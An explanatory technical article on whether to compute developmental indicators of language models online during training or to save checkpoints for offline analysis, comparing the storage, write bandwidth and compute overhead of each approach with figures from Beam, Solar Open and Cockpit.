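# Computing Indicators During Training or Saving Checkpoints for Later Analysis

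## What a training run computes, keeps and discards

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The training program sets them by feeding text through the network, measuring how badly the network predicted it, and shifting every weight slightly in a direction that should reduce the error. It repeats this for many thousands of steps. Most uses of the model require only the final set of weights.

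To find out when a model acquired an ability or an internal structure, researchers need measurements of it from different points in training. An indicator is a number or small summary that they compute from the state of a training run, such as the model's score on a fixed set of test questions. A developmental indicator is meant to show when a model acquires or changes an internal structure or a behaviour.

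Researchers can compute an indicator online, while training runs, using state that the training job already holds, or offline, using files that the run saved. The choice depends largely on how long the underlying quantity exists, which for some quantities is a fraction of a second.

### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of training text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many processors, says that batches for recent language models usually contain roughly 4 to 60 million tokens.

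In the forward pass, the batch goes through the network's layers in order. Each layer produces values, called activations, which feed the next layer. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program computes the loss, a single number that is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next.

The backward pass runs from the loss back to the first layer. It produces the gradient, which contains one number for each weight. That number is how fast the loss would change if the weight rose slightly. The calculation uses the activations from the forward pass, so the program has to keep them or recompute them.

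Last comes the optimizer, the rule that turns the gradient into a change of the weights. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) writes the general form as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t u_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $u_t$ for the direction of the update and $\eta_t$ for the step size. In the simplest method $u_t$ is the gradient itself. Large runs commonly use Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. The average of the squares follows the rule

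$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $\beta_2$ is a constant slightly below one, so old gradients fade slowly. Leaving aside some small corrections, Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of $v_t$. Weights with large or erratic recent gradients therefore take smaller steps than their raw gradients would suggest. The running averages make up the optimizer state.

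### What lasts and what vanishes

| Quantity | What it is | How long it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Intermediate values of every layer for every token | From the forward pass until the backward pass has used them |
| Per-example gradient | The gradient that one training example would give alone | Ordinary training never forms it |
| Batch gradient | The average gradient over the batch | Until the optimizer has used it |
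| Update | The change in the weights at this step | An instant within the optimizer step |
| Weights | The model itself | The whole run, with new values after each step |
| Optimizer state | Adam's running averages | The whole run, with new values after each step |
| Data position and random-number state | Which text comes next, and which random draws | The whole run, moving forward at each step |

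Training runs discard activations quickly because memory is limited. *Memory*, an engineering essay, estimates that training the large model DeepSeek-V3 without splitting or economising on anything would take more than 100 times the memory of one H100, a common training GPU (the processor that does the arithmetic). Engineers therefore split the batch into microbatches, run the forward and backward passes on each one, and add up the gradients. They release each microbatch's activations once its backward pass ends. Many also discard some activations during the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass. In a run like this, the complete activations for one batch never all exist at the same time.

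Per-example gradients are a stranger case. On paper the batch gradient is an average of them,

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

which suggests a program that computes each $g_i$ and then averages. Real training code skips the individual terms, as *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) points out. For each layer, one large matrix multiplication sums over all the tokens on the GPU at once, and the boundaries between examples disappear inside the arithmetic. Recovering them means stopping at every boundary, which *ZEMA* (2026) identifies as one source of extra cost for any method that needs them.

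Averaging gradients over a batch also discards how they differ between examples. If a weight's gradient is +3 on one example and −1 on another, the average is +1, the same as if both were +1, even though +3 and −1 would move the weight in opposite directions. Adam's running average of squared gradients does not preserve this difference, because Adam squares the gradient after it has been averaged over the batch, so it tracks only the size of the averaged gradient across steps.

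Each update is added to the weights, so it is preserved only as part of a sum. The difference between two copies of the weights saved 250 steps apart gives the net change over those steps, and a weight that moved away and returned looks the same as one that never moved. Even the quantities in the table that last the whole run keep only their current values, so their earlier values are lost unless somebody copies them.

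### How many GPUs share one model

Hugging Face counts 16 bytes of memory per weight in a common setup that mixes number formats: 2 for a working copy of the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two averages. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 gigabytes, the full memory of fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, not counting activations.

Engineers split the work of training across GPUs in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each GPU processes different examples with the same weights, so its backward pass produces a gradient for its own examples only. The GPUs then combine their gradients through a collective, a communication operation involving many GPUs. The simplest choice is an all-reduce, which sums the gradients and gives every GPU the total.

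That leaves thousands of identical copies in memory. Sharding removes them by assigning each GPU one slice of the model's state. Hugging Face describes three stages of this technique, known as ZeRO. The first shards only the optimizer state, the second also shards the gradients, and the third also shards the weights. Once the gradients are sharded, a reduce-scatter replaces the all-reduce. It sums the gradients in the same way but sends each GPU only the slice it needs. Each GPU starts with gradients from its own share of the examples and ends with the gradient from all the examples, but only for its own share of the weights, so it never holds the whole gradient.

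Very large runs also split the network itself across GPUs. Tensor parallelism divides individual weight matrices between GPUs, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts, and expert parallelism distributes these blocks across GPUs. The company Reflection pretrained Beam, an open model with 501.3 billion weights and 256 experts, on 6,144 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Reflection used one splitting scheme for the attention parts of the network and another for the experts. Reflection's software shards the optimizer state, gathers weights during the forward pass and reduce-scatters gradients during the backward pass. It transfers the weights and gradients in fixed-size chunks while other computation continues.

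Even a one-number indicator therefore requires communication between GPUs. The gradient norm measures the overall size of the gradient and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose one GPU holds the entry 3 and another the entry 4. Each squares its own entry, a collective adds 9 and 16, and the square root of 25 gives a norm of 5. With billions of entries, each GPU first sums its own squares, so it still contributes only one number. Reflection computed this norm online throughout training, along with the loss, activation statistics, the size of gradients and weights in each layer, and how evenly tokens spread across the experts.

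### Two kinds of checkpoint

Offline analysis starts from checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's state. A full checkpoint contains everything the job needs to resume training: weights, optimizer state, data position and random-number state. A weights-only checkpoint omits the other three. Thinking Machines' *Saving and Loading*, the manual for a commercial training service, describes a similar choice. One command saves weights for running the model. The other is slower and takes more storage, but also saves the optimizer state so that training can continue.

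The weights are enough for much offline analysis. A researcher can load them, run the model on any text, and measure its loss, answers or activations. Continuing the original run with the same updates also requires the optimizer state, because without it Adam would have to rebuild its averages from scratch.

PyTorch, the project behind a widely used training library, describes two ways to save state that is split into slices across GPUs. All GPUs can send their slices to a single process that writes one file, which is simple but slow because the whole model has to pass through one machine's connection to storage. Alternatively, each process can write its own part. Together AI documents a layout of this kind, with one file of weights per process and separate files for the optimizer and random-number states. In the system that *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes, each slice includes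 a record of its place in the full weight matrix, so the software can load the checkpoint onto a different arrangement of GPUs from the one that saved it.

Training teams save full checkpoints mainly so they can recover from crashes. Beam's pretraining needed 103 recoveries in 21.9 days. A recovery uses only the latest good checkpoint, so teams have no reason to keep older ones unless someone wants them for another purpose.

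### Induction heads and the case for a record

The best-known example of such a purpose is the study of induction heads. An attention head is a component that, for each token, draws information from earlier tokens in the text. Induction heads are attention heads that specialise in continuing repeated patterns. If "Marlow Finch" has occurred once and "Marlow" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed last time and makes "Finch" more probable. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the formation of these heads might be a source of a much broader skill, in-context learning, measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th.

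"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for the large models was perhaps 1 or 2% of training. In the same window, the in-context learning measure rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss) to about 0.4, where it stayed, and the loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and never gained much in-context learning.

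A final model has induction heads and can learn in context, but it doesn't show that the two emerged together. That evidence came from snapshots saved during training, which covered only 15 points in time for the large models. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that this weakened their evidence, because with so few points, two changes that happened close together can look simultaneous. A third change might also have caused both. Their evidence was stronger for small models, where removing induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning, but they did not run that test on their full-scale models.

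Analyzing only the final model can also hide what mattered earlier in training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports an experiment on small two-layer networks. Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output barely affected the finished network, whose accuracy fell by 0.01 points to 99.98%. The same cut in earlier checkpoints showed that those heads had once helped to lower the loss. Naomi Saphra had warned of this kind of mistake in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient. Some features of a trained network may be leftovers from earlier in training, like the human tailbone, so Saphra recommended repeating any analysis on several checkpoints from early and late in training. Saphra also accepted that simple claims about a finished model can be made without its training history, and that claims about causes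 require experiments whatever that history shows.

### Three scarce things

Before anyone had described induction heads, no team could have written a score for them into its training code, but a team that had kept early checkpoints could still compute one afterwards. Theory can give some idea of when a known structure will emerge, but not when a change that nobody has yet identified will occur. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified setting the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that time.

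Online measurement takes up training time and requires researchers to know in advance what will matter, but its results are tiny and it can record every step. Offline analysis lets researchers put off many of their questions, but it requires storage and does not record what happens between checkpoints. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens. To be sure of catching a change that lasted 2.5 billion tokens at an unknown point in such a run, a team would need roughly 9,500 evenly spaced checkpoints. Logging a metric at every step would also catch the change, but the team would have to choose the right metric before the run.

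Scientists who simulate physical systems on supercomputers have long faced the same choice. They call analysis during the run "in situ" and analysis of saved files "post hoc". In *In Situ In Transit Hybrid Analysis with Catalyst-ADIOS2*, Mazen, Gombert and colleagues (2024) treat in situ analysis as the standard way around the storage bottleneck in large simulations. They write that its well-known drawback is that users must anticipate the shape of their data before the simulation runs, which is sometimes impossible.

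## What dense checkpoint storage costs

The size of a checkpoint is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that the training program saves for each one. Hugging Face's count of training memory, 16 bytes per weight, gives most of the answer. Two of those bytes hold the gradient, which a program that saves between steps can leave out. For a model with $N$ parameters, that leaves

$$\text{full checkpoint} \approx N \times (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 14N \text{ bytes}$$

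The 2 bytes hold the 16-bit working copy of each weight, the first 4 hold the more precise 32-bit copy that the optimizer updates, called the master weight, and the other 8 hold Adam's averages. A program could omit the working copy, since rounding the master weight reproduces it, and store only 12 bytes per parameter. Either way, most of a full checkpoint is not needed to run the model.

### Published checkpoint sizes

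*DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) measured the checkpoint files that DeepSpeed, a common training library, writes for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The 16-bit weights took 13 GB, the 32-bit optimizer files 82 GB, and random-number seeds, settings and other bookkeeping about 40 MB. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers a larger model, Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters that several companies trained on a cluster of 504 GPUs. *BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculated a checkpoint size for GPT-3. The table compares these with the two sizes in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

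| Model | Parameters | Full checkpoint | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 95 GB | 13.6 |
| Solar Open | 102 billion | 1.3 TB | 12.7 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 2.3 TB | 13.1 |
| Beam, pretraining | 501.3 billion | 7.7 TB | 15.4 |
| Beam, reinforcement learning | 501.3 billion | 14.5 TB | 28.9 |

Beam's pretraining checkpoint is about 0.7 TB larger than the formula of 14 bytes per parameter gives. Reflection used 32-bit master weights and optimizer state, as the formula assumes, but published no breakdown of the total, so the source of the excess is unclear. The last row comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempted tasks and training reinforced the attempts that scored well. Those checkpoints also recorded the state of the pipeline that prepares tasks and collects attempts, but it is unclear how much of the additional 6.8 TB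 this accounts for.

The size of a full checkpoint depends on all of a model's parameters, including those a given token doesn't use. Beam applies only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters to each token, and the computation per step depends mainly on the smaller number. A model without experts that needed the same computation per token would have a full checkpoint of about 0.33 TB. Dense checkpointing therefore takes more storage relative to training computation for mixture-of-experts models than for models without experts.

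A weights-only checkpoint is much smaller than a full one. Reflection's 16-bit release of Beam takes up 933.81 GiB (1.0 TB), which is 2 bytes per parameter and 13% of the size of the full checkpoint.

### All of Beam's checkpoints

Reflection saved a full checkpoint every 250 steps of pretraining. The number of steps follows from the learning rate schedule. Reflection raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3,547 steps, which used 178.53 billion tokens, so each batch contained about 50.3 million tokens (3,072 sequences of 16,384 tokens). The whole run used 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives

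$$\frac{23.8 \times 10^{12}}{50.3 \times 10^{6}} \approx 473{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

and about 1,890 checkpoints. At 7.7 TB each, they would fill 14.6 petabytes (PB, thousands of TB). Weights-only copies from the same steps would fill 1.9 PB. These totals are estimates, because Reflection adjusted the checkpoint frequency for the last fifth of the steps.

In reinforcement learning, Reflection saved 14.5 TB every 2 steps. At that rate, 100 steps of training leave 725 TB.

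Steps that counted towards the final model took about 3 seconds each and made up 77% of the 21.9 days of pretraining. The job saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, so while training was making progress it wrote one roughly every 13 minutes, an average of 10 GB per second. This interval is still coarse for studying how models develop, because 250 steps cover 12.6 billion tokens, about five times the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

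### Writing and keeping are separate costs

Reflection needed these checkpoints to recover from failures, whether or not anyone planned to study them. Each of the run's 103 restarts lost the training done since the last save. With a save every 13 minutes, that was six or seven minutes of work on average. On the Solar Open cluster, where the main stage of training saved a checkpoint every 2 hours and 13 minutes, Lablup found that 23 abnormal terminations lost an average of 59 minutes each.

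The Young/Daly model is a standard formula for balancing these losses against the time spent saving. It gives the best interval between saves as $\sqrt{2\delta M}$, where $\delta$ is the time one save takes and $M$ is the average time between failures. For Solar Open's main stage, the formula gives 45 minutes, a third of the interval the team used. The interval is shorter when saves are faster, so teams have a reason to save more often each time checkpointing software improves.

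Teams normally delete that record as they go. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on runs with one or a few GPUs, recommends keeping only the two latest checkpoints. For Beam, those two would occupy 15.4 TB at any time, while keeping every checkpoint would occupy 14.6 PB by the end. The training job would write the same amount of data either way, so a run that already saves this often can store dense checkpoints largely by not deleting them.

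The checkpoints still take up storage space. Data on the Solar Open cluster's storage system grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB in 55 days, which Lablup attributes mainly to accumulating checkpoints. At that pace, the 2,252 TB system would have filled up in another four and a half months. Keeping all of Beam's pretraining checkpoints would fill it in three and a half days.

Writing checkpoints may also become slower as storage fills. During the same 55 days, the Solar Open cluster's peak checkpoint write rate fell from about 43 to 31 GB per second, although each machine wrote as much as before. Lablup lists the growing volume of stored data as one possible reason but did not establish the cause. Teams can limit this buildup by moving old checkpoints to slower, cheaper storage in the background. Verma recommends a similar approach for small clusters, which is to write checkpoints to a fast local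 disk first and copy them to network storage later. The network storage in that case accepted only about 50 MB per second, so 152 GB took 50 minutes.

### Copying state while training continues

*GoCkpt* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of saving a checkpoint. In the snapshot phase, the program copies the state from GPU memory to the machine's ordinary memory. In the persist phase, it writes that copy to disk. The simplest programs pause training for both phases. Asynchronous checkpointing pauses training only for the snapshot and leaves the slower persist phase to a background process.

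The program can remove most of the remaining pause by starting the next training iteration immediately and copying the weights and optimizer state during its forward and backward passes. Maurya and colleagues point out that these passes don't change the weights or optimizer state, so both stay fixed until the optimizer step. GPUs have separate hardware for such copies, so the copying and the passes interfere little with each other.

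Suppose a training job has to save its state after step 1,000. It begins the forward and backward passes of step 1,001 immediately, while the state is still being copied. If the optimizer updated the weights before the copy finished, the file would mix weights from steps 1,000 and 1,001. Reflection's software prevents this with a "mutation fence", a check just before the optimizer step that pauses training only if the copy is unfinished. Writing to disk can continue long after the fence, because by then the disk process works from its own copy.

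Reflection also moved disk writing into a separate service on each machine, so a hang in the storage system cannot freeze the training program. If the training job crashes, the service can still finish writing a checkpoint it has already received. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the effect on training time as negligible but gives no number.

The snapshot probably took little work in Beam's case, because 7.7 TB spread evenly over 6,144 GPUs is only 1.25 GB per GPU. Maurya and colleagues tested harder conditions, with 10 to 15 GB on each GPU and a save after every step. For models of up to 70 billion parameters, their method cut total training time by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 compared with an established asynchronous system and their own earlier one.

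Zhang and colleagues went further and spread one snapshot over three steps, copying a third of the state during each. Because the parts come from different steps, their program also copies the gradients from those steps and uses the CPU to bring the older parts up to date. This cut interruptions by up to 86.7% compared with copying within a single step, but training throughput rose by only 4.8% because single-step copying already caused little interruption.

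None of these methods makes the disks faster, so storage bandwidth limits how often checkpoints can be saved even when the GPUs never stop. The program holds each copy in ordinary memory, and when that memory is full the next checkpoint has to wait. On the Solar Open cluster, checkpoints reached storage at an average of 40 GB per second. At that speed, a full Beam checkpoint would take a little over three minutes to write, or about 60 training steps, and a weights-only copy would take about 25 seconds, or 8 steps.

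### Measured stalls

Lablup identified 523 saves in 55 days from bursts of traffic to the storage system. GPU utilisation stayed above 99% between saves and dipped briefly at each one. Saves took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds each, depending on the stage of training, and together took up 0.22 to 0.61% of training time. The estimate is rough because the monitoring system took a reading only every 30 seconds. It also counts the whole burst of writing as lost time, though the GPUs may have stopped for less.

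The storage system could in principle accept 250 GB per second, but saves used only 16% of that. In most bursts, at least 50 of the machines wrote at once. An average write request took 2 seconds and spent 93% of that time waiting in a queue. Such problems are hard to find in advance. An earlier storage bottleneck on the same cluster appeared with 60 machines but not in tests with two to four.

Reading a checkpoint back was much slower than writing one. Across 20 restarts, loading the checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average. Anyone who plans to restart training from old checkpoints will need to allow for this loading time separately.

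Blocking saves on small systems can slow training far more. Verma recorded one in a reinforcement learning run on a model with 30 billion parameters, where a training step normally took about 735 seconds but took 965 seconds with a save, 31% longer. The handbook also lists about 770 seconds for the save itself. That is hard to reconcile with an increase of only 230 seconds, because a save that blocked training for its full length would have more than doubled the step time. If the 230-second figure is right, saving at every step would add 31% to the training time, and saving every 20 steps would add 1.6%.

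### Saving only the weights

Dropping the optimizer state and master weights makes a Beam checkpoint 7.7 times smaller. In tests of behaviour, the saved model gives almost the same answers as the model would have given at that step, because training used the remaining 16-bit weights in its forward passes.

Weights-only checkpoints are less reliable for measuring how the weights moved. The 16-bit format that Beam uses has only 8 significant binary digits, so near 0.01 the available values are about 0.00006 apart. By the end of pretraining, Beam's learning rate had fallen to 0.00000076. With Adam, a typical update is no larger than about the learning rate, so a weight of 0.01 would need about 80 updates in the same direction to reach the next available value. The master weight records each update, but the 16-bit copy doesn't change until it jumps to the next value. Peng and colleagues saw the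 same effect in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, in which only 15% of the 16-bit weights differed between steps 500 and 501. An indicator that compares closely spaced weights-only checkpoints may therefore show no change in most of the weights even though the master weights changed.

This is more pronounced in coarser formats. Reflection also released a 0.5 TB version of Beam that stores most of its weights as 8-bit numbers. Copies like that would be adequate for many behavioural tests, but rounding would erase small changes in individual weights.

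### Saving only the layers that changed

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LayerCheck*, save different layers at different times. At every step, their program measures the relative change in each layer,

$$u_\ell(t) = \frac{\text{mean}\,|W_\ell(t) - W_\ell(t-1)|}{\text{mean}\,|W_\ell(t-1)|}$$

where $W_\ell(t)$ stands for the weights of layer $\ell$ after step $t$. It adds these values up, and when a layer's total passes a threshold, usually 0.001, it saves that layer with its optimizer state and resets the total to zero. The program also saves any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without a save. After a crash, it assembles a model from the latest copy of each layer.

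LayerCheck's headline result is a 22.6-fold reduction in storage compared with LowDiff, a rival method that already saves only changes. This is the best result among three models, all small and all in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower data). For the 7-billion-parameter model, full checkpoints at every step would have taken 180 TB, while LowDiff took 19 TB and LayerCheck took 1.2 TB. That is 150 times less than the full checkpoints, but hardly anyone saves a full checkpoint at every step. The same 1.2 TB would hold 11 full checkpoints, one for every 150 steps of the run.

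The assembled model also never existed during training, because its layers come from different steps. In the 7-billion-parameter run, the layers were on average about 106 steps out of date, each by a different amount. This did little harm to recovery, as the loss after restarts stayed within 0.54% of an uninterrupted run. It is a more serious problem for studying how mechanisms develop. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, so a model that combines an old copy of one layer with a new copy of the other could show the mechanism forming too early, too late or not at all. Measurements within a single layer avoid this problem, because each layer's file has an exact step number.

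The threshold introduces a second bias because it depends only on how far weights move, so a small movement with a large effect on behaviour may not trigger a save. Storage savings would probably be smaller in early pretraining, when learning rates are much higher than in fine-tuning and most layers would often pass the threshold.

### Saving differences between checkpoints

Compression can shrink a series of checkpoints without losing anything. Peng and colleagues keep one complete copy of the 16-bit weights as a base. For each later checkpoint they store one bit per weight, which marks whether the weight has changed since the base, followed by the new values of those that have. For $n$ weights, of which $n_c$ have changed, this takes

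$$\frac{n}{8} + 2n_c \text{ bytes}$$

instead of $2n$. If 15% of the weights have changed, the file is 4.7 times smaller. If none has, it is 16 times smaller, which is the ratio that Peng and colleagues advertise. They came close to it one step after the base, late in the training of GPT-2 Medium, and stayed above 8 for the next ten steps. Since 16-bit weights make up only 2 of the 14 bytes in a full checkpoint, even the ideal case would reduce the whole file by just 13%.

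In *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots*, Waddington and Constantinescu (2024) studied checkpoints saved further apart, using over 28 TiB of published checkpoints from six models. They compared each snapshot with the next bit by bit, which turns every unchanged bit into a zero, and then compressed the result to about 60% of the original size. For a sample of weights from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, the figure fell from about 40% early in training to under 10% near the end. The last few bits of each weight kept flipping almost at random throughout training, which limits how much any lossless method can compress checkpoints.

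These files don't distort later analysis, because the original can be recovered exactly. But when each file holds only the difference from the previous one, a researcher has to read the whole chain to rebuild a late checkpoint, and one damaged file makes all later ones unusable. A long series therefore needs a complete copy now and then. Compression speed is less of a concern. Waddington and Constantinescu compressed 2.78 GiB per second with 16 processor cores, and at that rate a single machine could compress Beam's 16-bit weights in under six minutes.

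Compression saves space mostly near the end of training, when the learning rate is low and the weights change least. But structures worth studying can form much earlier, as induction heads did in the first 1 or 2% of training in the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied. A team that wants many early checkpoints should expect them to compress poorly.

### Saving rounded optimizer state

The remaining 12 bytes per parameter are harder to compress losslessly, so some methods round them. Peng and colleagues sort the values in each block of optimizer state (including the master weights) into up to 16 groups and store each value as an 8-bit number within its group. They report that this roughly halves the size. Combined with their best result for the 16-bit weights, it would make a full checkpoint about 2.3 times smaller.

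When they resumed GPT-2 Medium from such a checkpoint, the loss was off by about 4.5%. That may be acceptable after a crash, but it is a problem for repeating a stretch of training exactly. Compression error would also affect indicators computed from the optimizer state. The relative error was much larger for Adam's average gradient than for its average squared gradient, and it is largest where values are near zero, so estimates of which weights had nearly stopped moving would be affected most. Peng and colleagues cite a more aggressive method, ExCP, that shrinks checkpoints by up to 70 times, but they warn that training resumed from its files can begin with a jump in loss that takes hundreds or thousands of steps to repair.

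The table below gives rough totals for applying each main option to all 1,890 of Beam's pretraining checkpoints. The third row assumes that Beam's weights compress as well as those of the public models.

| What the team keeps | Size of each copy | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoints | 7.7 TB | 14.6 PB |
| 16-bit weights | 1.0 TB | 1.9 PB |
| 16-bit weights, as compressed differences | about 0.6 TB | about 1.1 PB |
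| 8-bit weights | 0.5 TB | 0.95 PB |

### Storing activations instead

Many indicators depend on activations, but saving activations directly can take more storage than saving checkpoints. The best-documented example of storing them at scale is *Gemma Scope* (2024), which trained sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into a larger number of simpler features. *Gemma Scope* ran the finished models over about 8 billion tokens. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations from one place in one layer filled about 100 TiB, or about 14 kilobytes per token. Activations from all the places and layers in the 2B and 9B models took about 17 PiB, more than all the full checkpoints from Beam's pretraining combined. That total covers each model at only one point in its development.

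The project stored the activations because it needed to read them many times. It calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days usually cost at least ten times less than running the model again to regenerate them. Developmental indicators offer less opportunity for reuse, because a researcher who wants one number from each checkpoint can run the model, compute the number and discard the activations.

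The approach is infeasible for an entire training run. Beam has 52 layers, and the vector passed from one layer to the next has 5,120 entries. At 2 bytes per entry, storing one vector per layer takes 0.53 MB per token. A single batch would produce 27 TB, as much as three and a half full checkpoints, and all of pretraining would produce about 12.7 million TB.

For a small, fixed set of test texts, though, saved activations take less space than saved weights. At 0.53 MB per token, activations for 100,000 tokens take 53 GB, about a twentieth of a weights-only copy, and they reach the size of that copy at roughly 1.9 million tokens. Reflection's checkpointing service could handle such exports, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the same machinery can save activations as well as weights. However, saved activations support fewer analyses because they cover only the texts and layers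 chosen before the run. With saved weights, researchers can produce activations for any text, and they can switch off parts of the model to see what happens, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads.

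## What it costs to compute an indicator during training

The main drawback of an online indicator is the time it adds to training. A useful unit for this time is the pass, which is one forward and backward pass over a full training batch. A pass accounts for nearly all the arithmetic in a training step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation that training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. The forward pass accounts for about a third of these, because the backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass.

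The table shows roughly how much computation each indicator takes for a batch of $B$ tokens or $n$ examples. It leaves out communication between GPUs, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

| Kind of indicator | Example | Formula | Extra work per measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of the step | Gradient norm | $\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$ | Less than a millionth of a pass |
| Score on a fixed probe set | Average loss on $P$ tokens | $\frac{1}{P}\sum_i \ell_i$ | $P/(3B)$ passes |
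| Per-example gradient statistic | Spread around the average gradient | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g_i-\hat g\rVert^2$ | About 0.03 to 0.25 passes with efficient code |
| Curvature | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$ | $\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\lVert Hv\rVert$ | One to about 100 passes |
| Sampling | Local learning coefficient | $n\beta\,(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*))$ | Thousands to a million passes, usually on small batches |

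### Numbers the step already produces

The loss requires no extra computation, because the program computes it anyway. The gradient norm takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters, while the forward and backward passes take $6NB$ for a batch of $B$ tokens. The ratio is $1/(3B)$, or one part in 12 million for a batch of 4 million tokens. In Beam the share is higher, about one part in 7 million, because each token uses only a small part of the model. Reading the gradient from memory takes longer than this arithmetic, but each of Beam's 6,144 GPUs would have only about 82 million entries to read.

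Computing the size of the update, $\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert$, adds equally little overhead if the program sums the squares inside the optimizer, while the update still exists. The distance from the starting point, $\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert$, also takes little arithmetic, but it requires a copy of the initial weights. For Beam, a 16-bit copy would use about 160 MB of additional memory on each GPU.

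### Running the model on fixed texts

A probe set is a fixed collection of texts on which the team tests the model repeatedly. Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning is an indicator of this kind, and 100,000 tokens would hold 200 passages long enough to compute it. Scoring such texts requires only a forward pass. If the team runs $P$ probe tokens every $k$ steps, the overhead is about

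$$\frac{P}{3Bk}$$

Computing an indicator adds proportionally less arithmetic when training batches are large. Running a 100,000-token probe after every step would add about 0.07% to Beam's training arithmetic, and a million-token probe would add 0.7%. In a small run with 16,384 tokens per batch, the 100,000-token probe would take twice as much arithmetic as the training step.

The added time on a large cluster would be greater than these percentages suggest. If 100,000 tokens are split across 6,144 GPUs, each GPU gets about 16, far too few to keep the hardware busy. Tests in which the model writes an answer are even slower because it has to generate tokens one at a time.

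### Cockpit's measurements

Per-example gradients and curvature give information that the loss and the gradient norm lack. An early attempt to measure them routinely was a monitoring tool that Schneider, Dangel and Hennig presented in *Cockpit* (2021). One of its indicators, the norm test, is based on

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert g_i-\hat g\rVert^2}{\lVert\hat g\rVert^2}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient from example $i$ and $\hat g$ is the average. For the earlier example of a weight with gradients of +3 and −1, the formula gives 4. If both are +1, it gives 0.

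The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the gradient changes as the weights change. Its largest eigenvalue measures the curvature in the sharpest direction. For a model with $N$ weights, the matrix has $N^2$ entries, too many to store, but a program can multiply it by a vector with about as much computation as one gradient. To find the largest eigenvalue, Cockpit starts with a vector and repeats this multiplication until the result converges, up to 100 times. Each multiplication uses the result of the last, so they cannot run in parallel on extra GPUs.

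The Hessian's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, reflects average curvature. For the networks that Schneider and colleagues considered, computing it exactly takes about one extra backward pass for each class the network can predict. An image classifier with 10 categories needs about 10 extra passes, but a language model has one class for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands or more. Cockpit can also estimate curvature by random sampling, which takes one extra backward pass by default.

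The tool offered three configurations. The overheads below come from a network with about 0.9 million parameters that classified small images on one GPU.

| Configuration | Indicators | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Gradient norm, update size, distance from the start, how far each update overshoots the estimated low point, three tests of disagreement between examples, a histogram of per-example gradient entries | Well under 100% at every step |
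| Business | All of economy, plus the Hessian trace and a comparison of curvature with gradient noise | 140% at every step |
| Full | All of business, plus the largest Hessian eigenvalue and a joint histogram of weights and gradients | No major increase when measured every 64 steps |

Indicators based only on gradients added at most about 25% each, and those based on the Hessian trace or diagonal added less than 100% each. The business configuration added less than the sum of its indicators' individual overheads, which exceeded 200%, because several indicators share calculations.

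Measuring every $k$ steps divides the average overhead by $k$, so an overhead of 140% falls to about 2.2% with one measurement every 64 steps. Even the full set added almost no overhead when measured once per pass through the training data. On ResNet-50, a much larger image network, measuring the economy set every fourth step kept training within twice its normal time, while the full set was close to impractical.

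Schneider and colleagues describe a run in which the loss, the gradient norm and the distance from the start hardly changed during roughly the first 100 steps, as if training were stuck. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, which takes more compute to measure, fell throughout that period, and the loss began to improve afterwards. A team that logged only the first three indicators would have seen no sign of this change.

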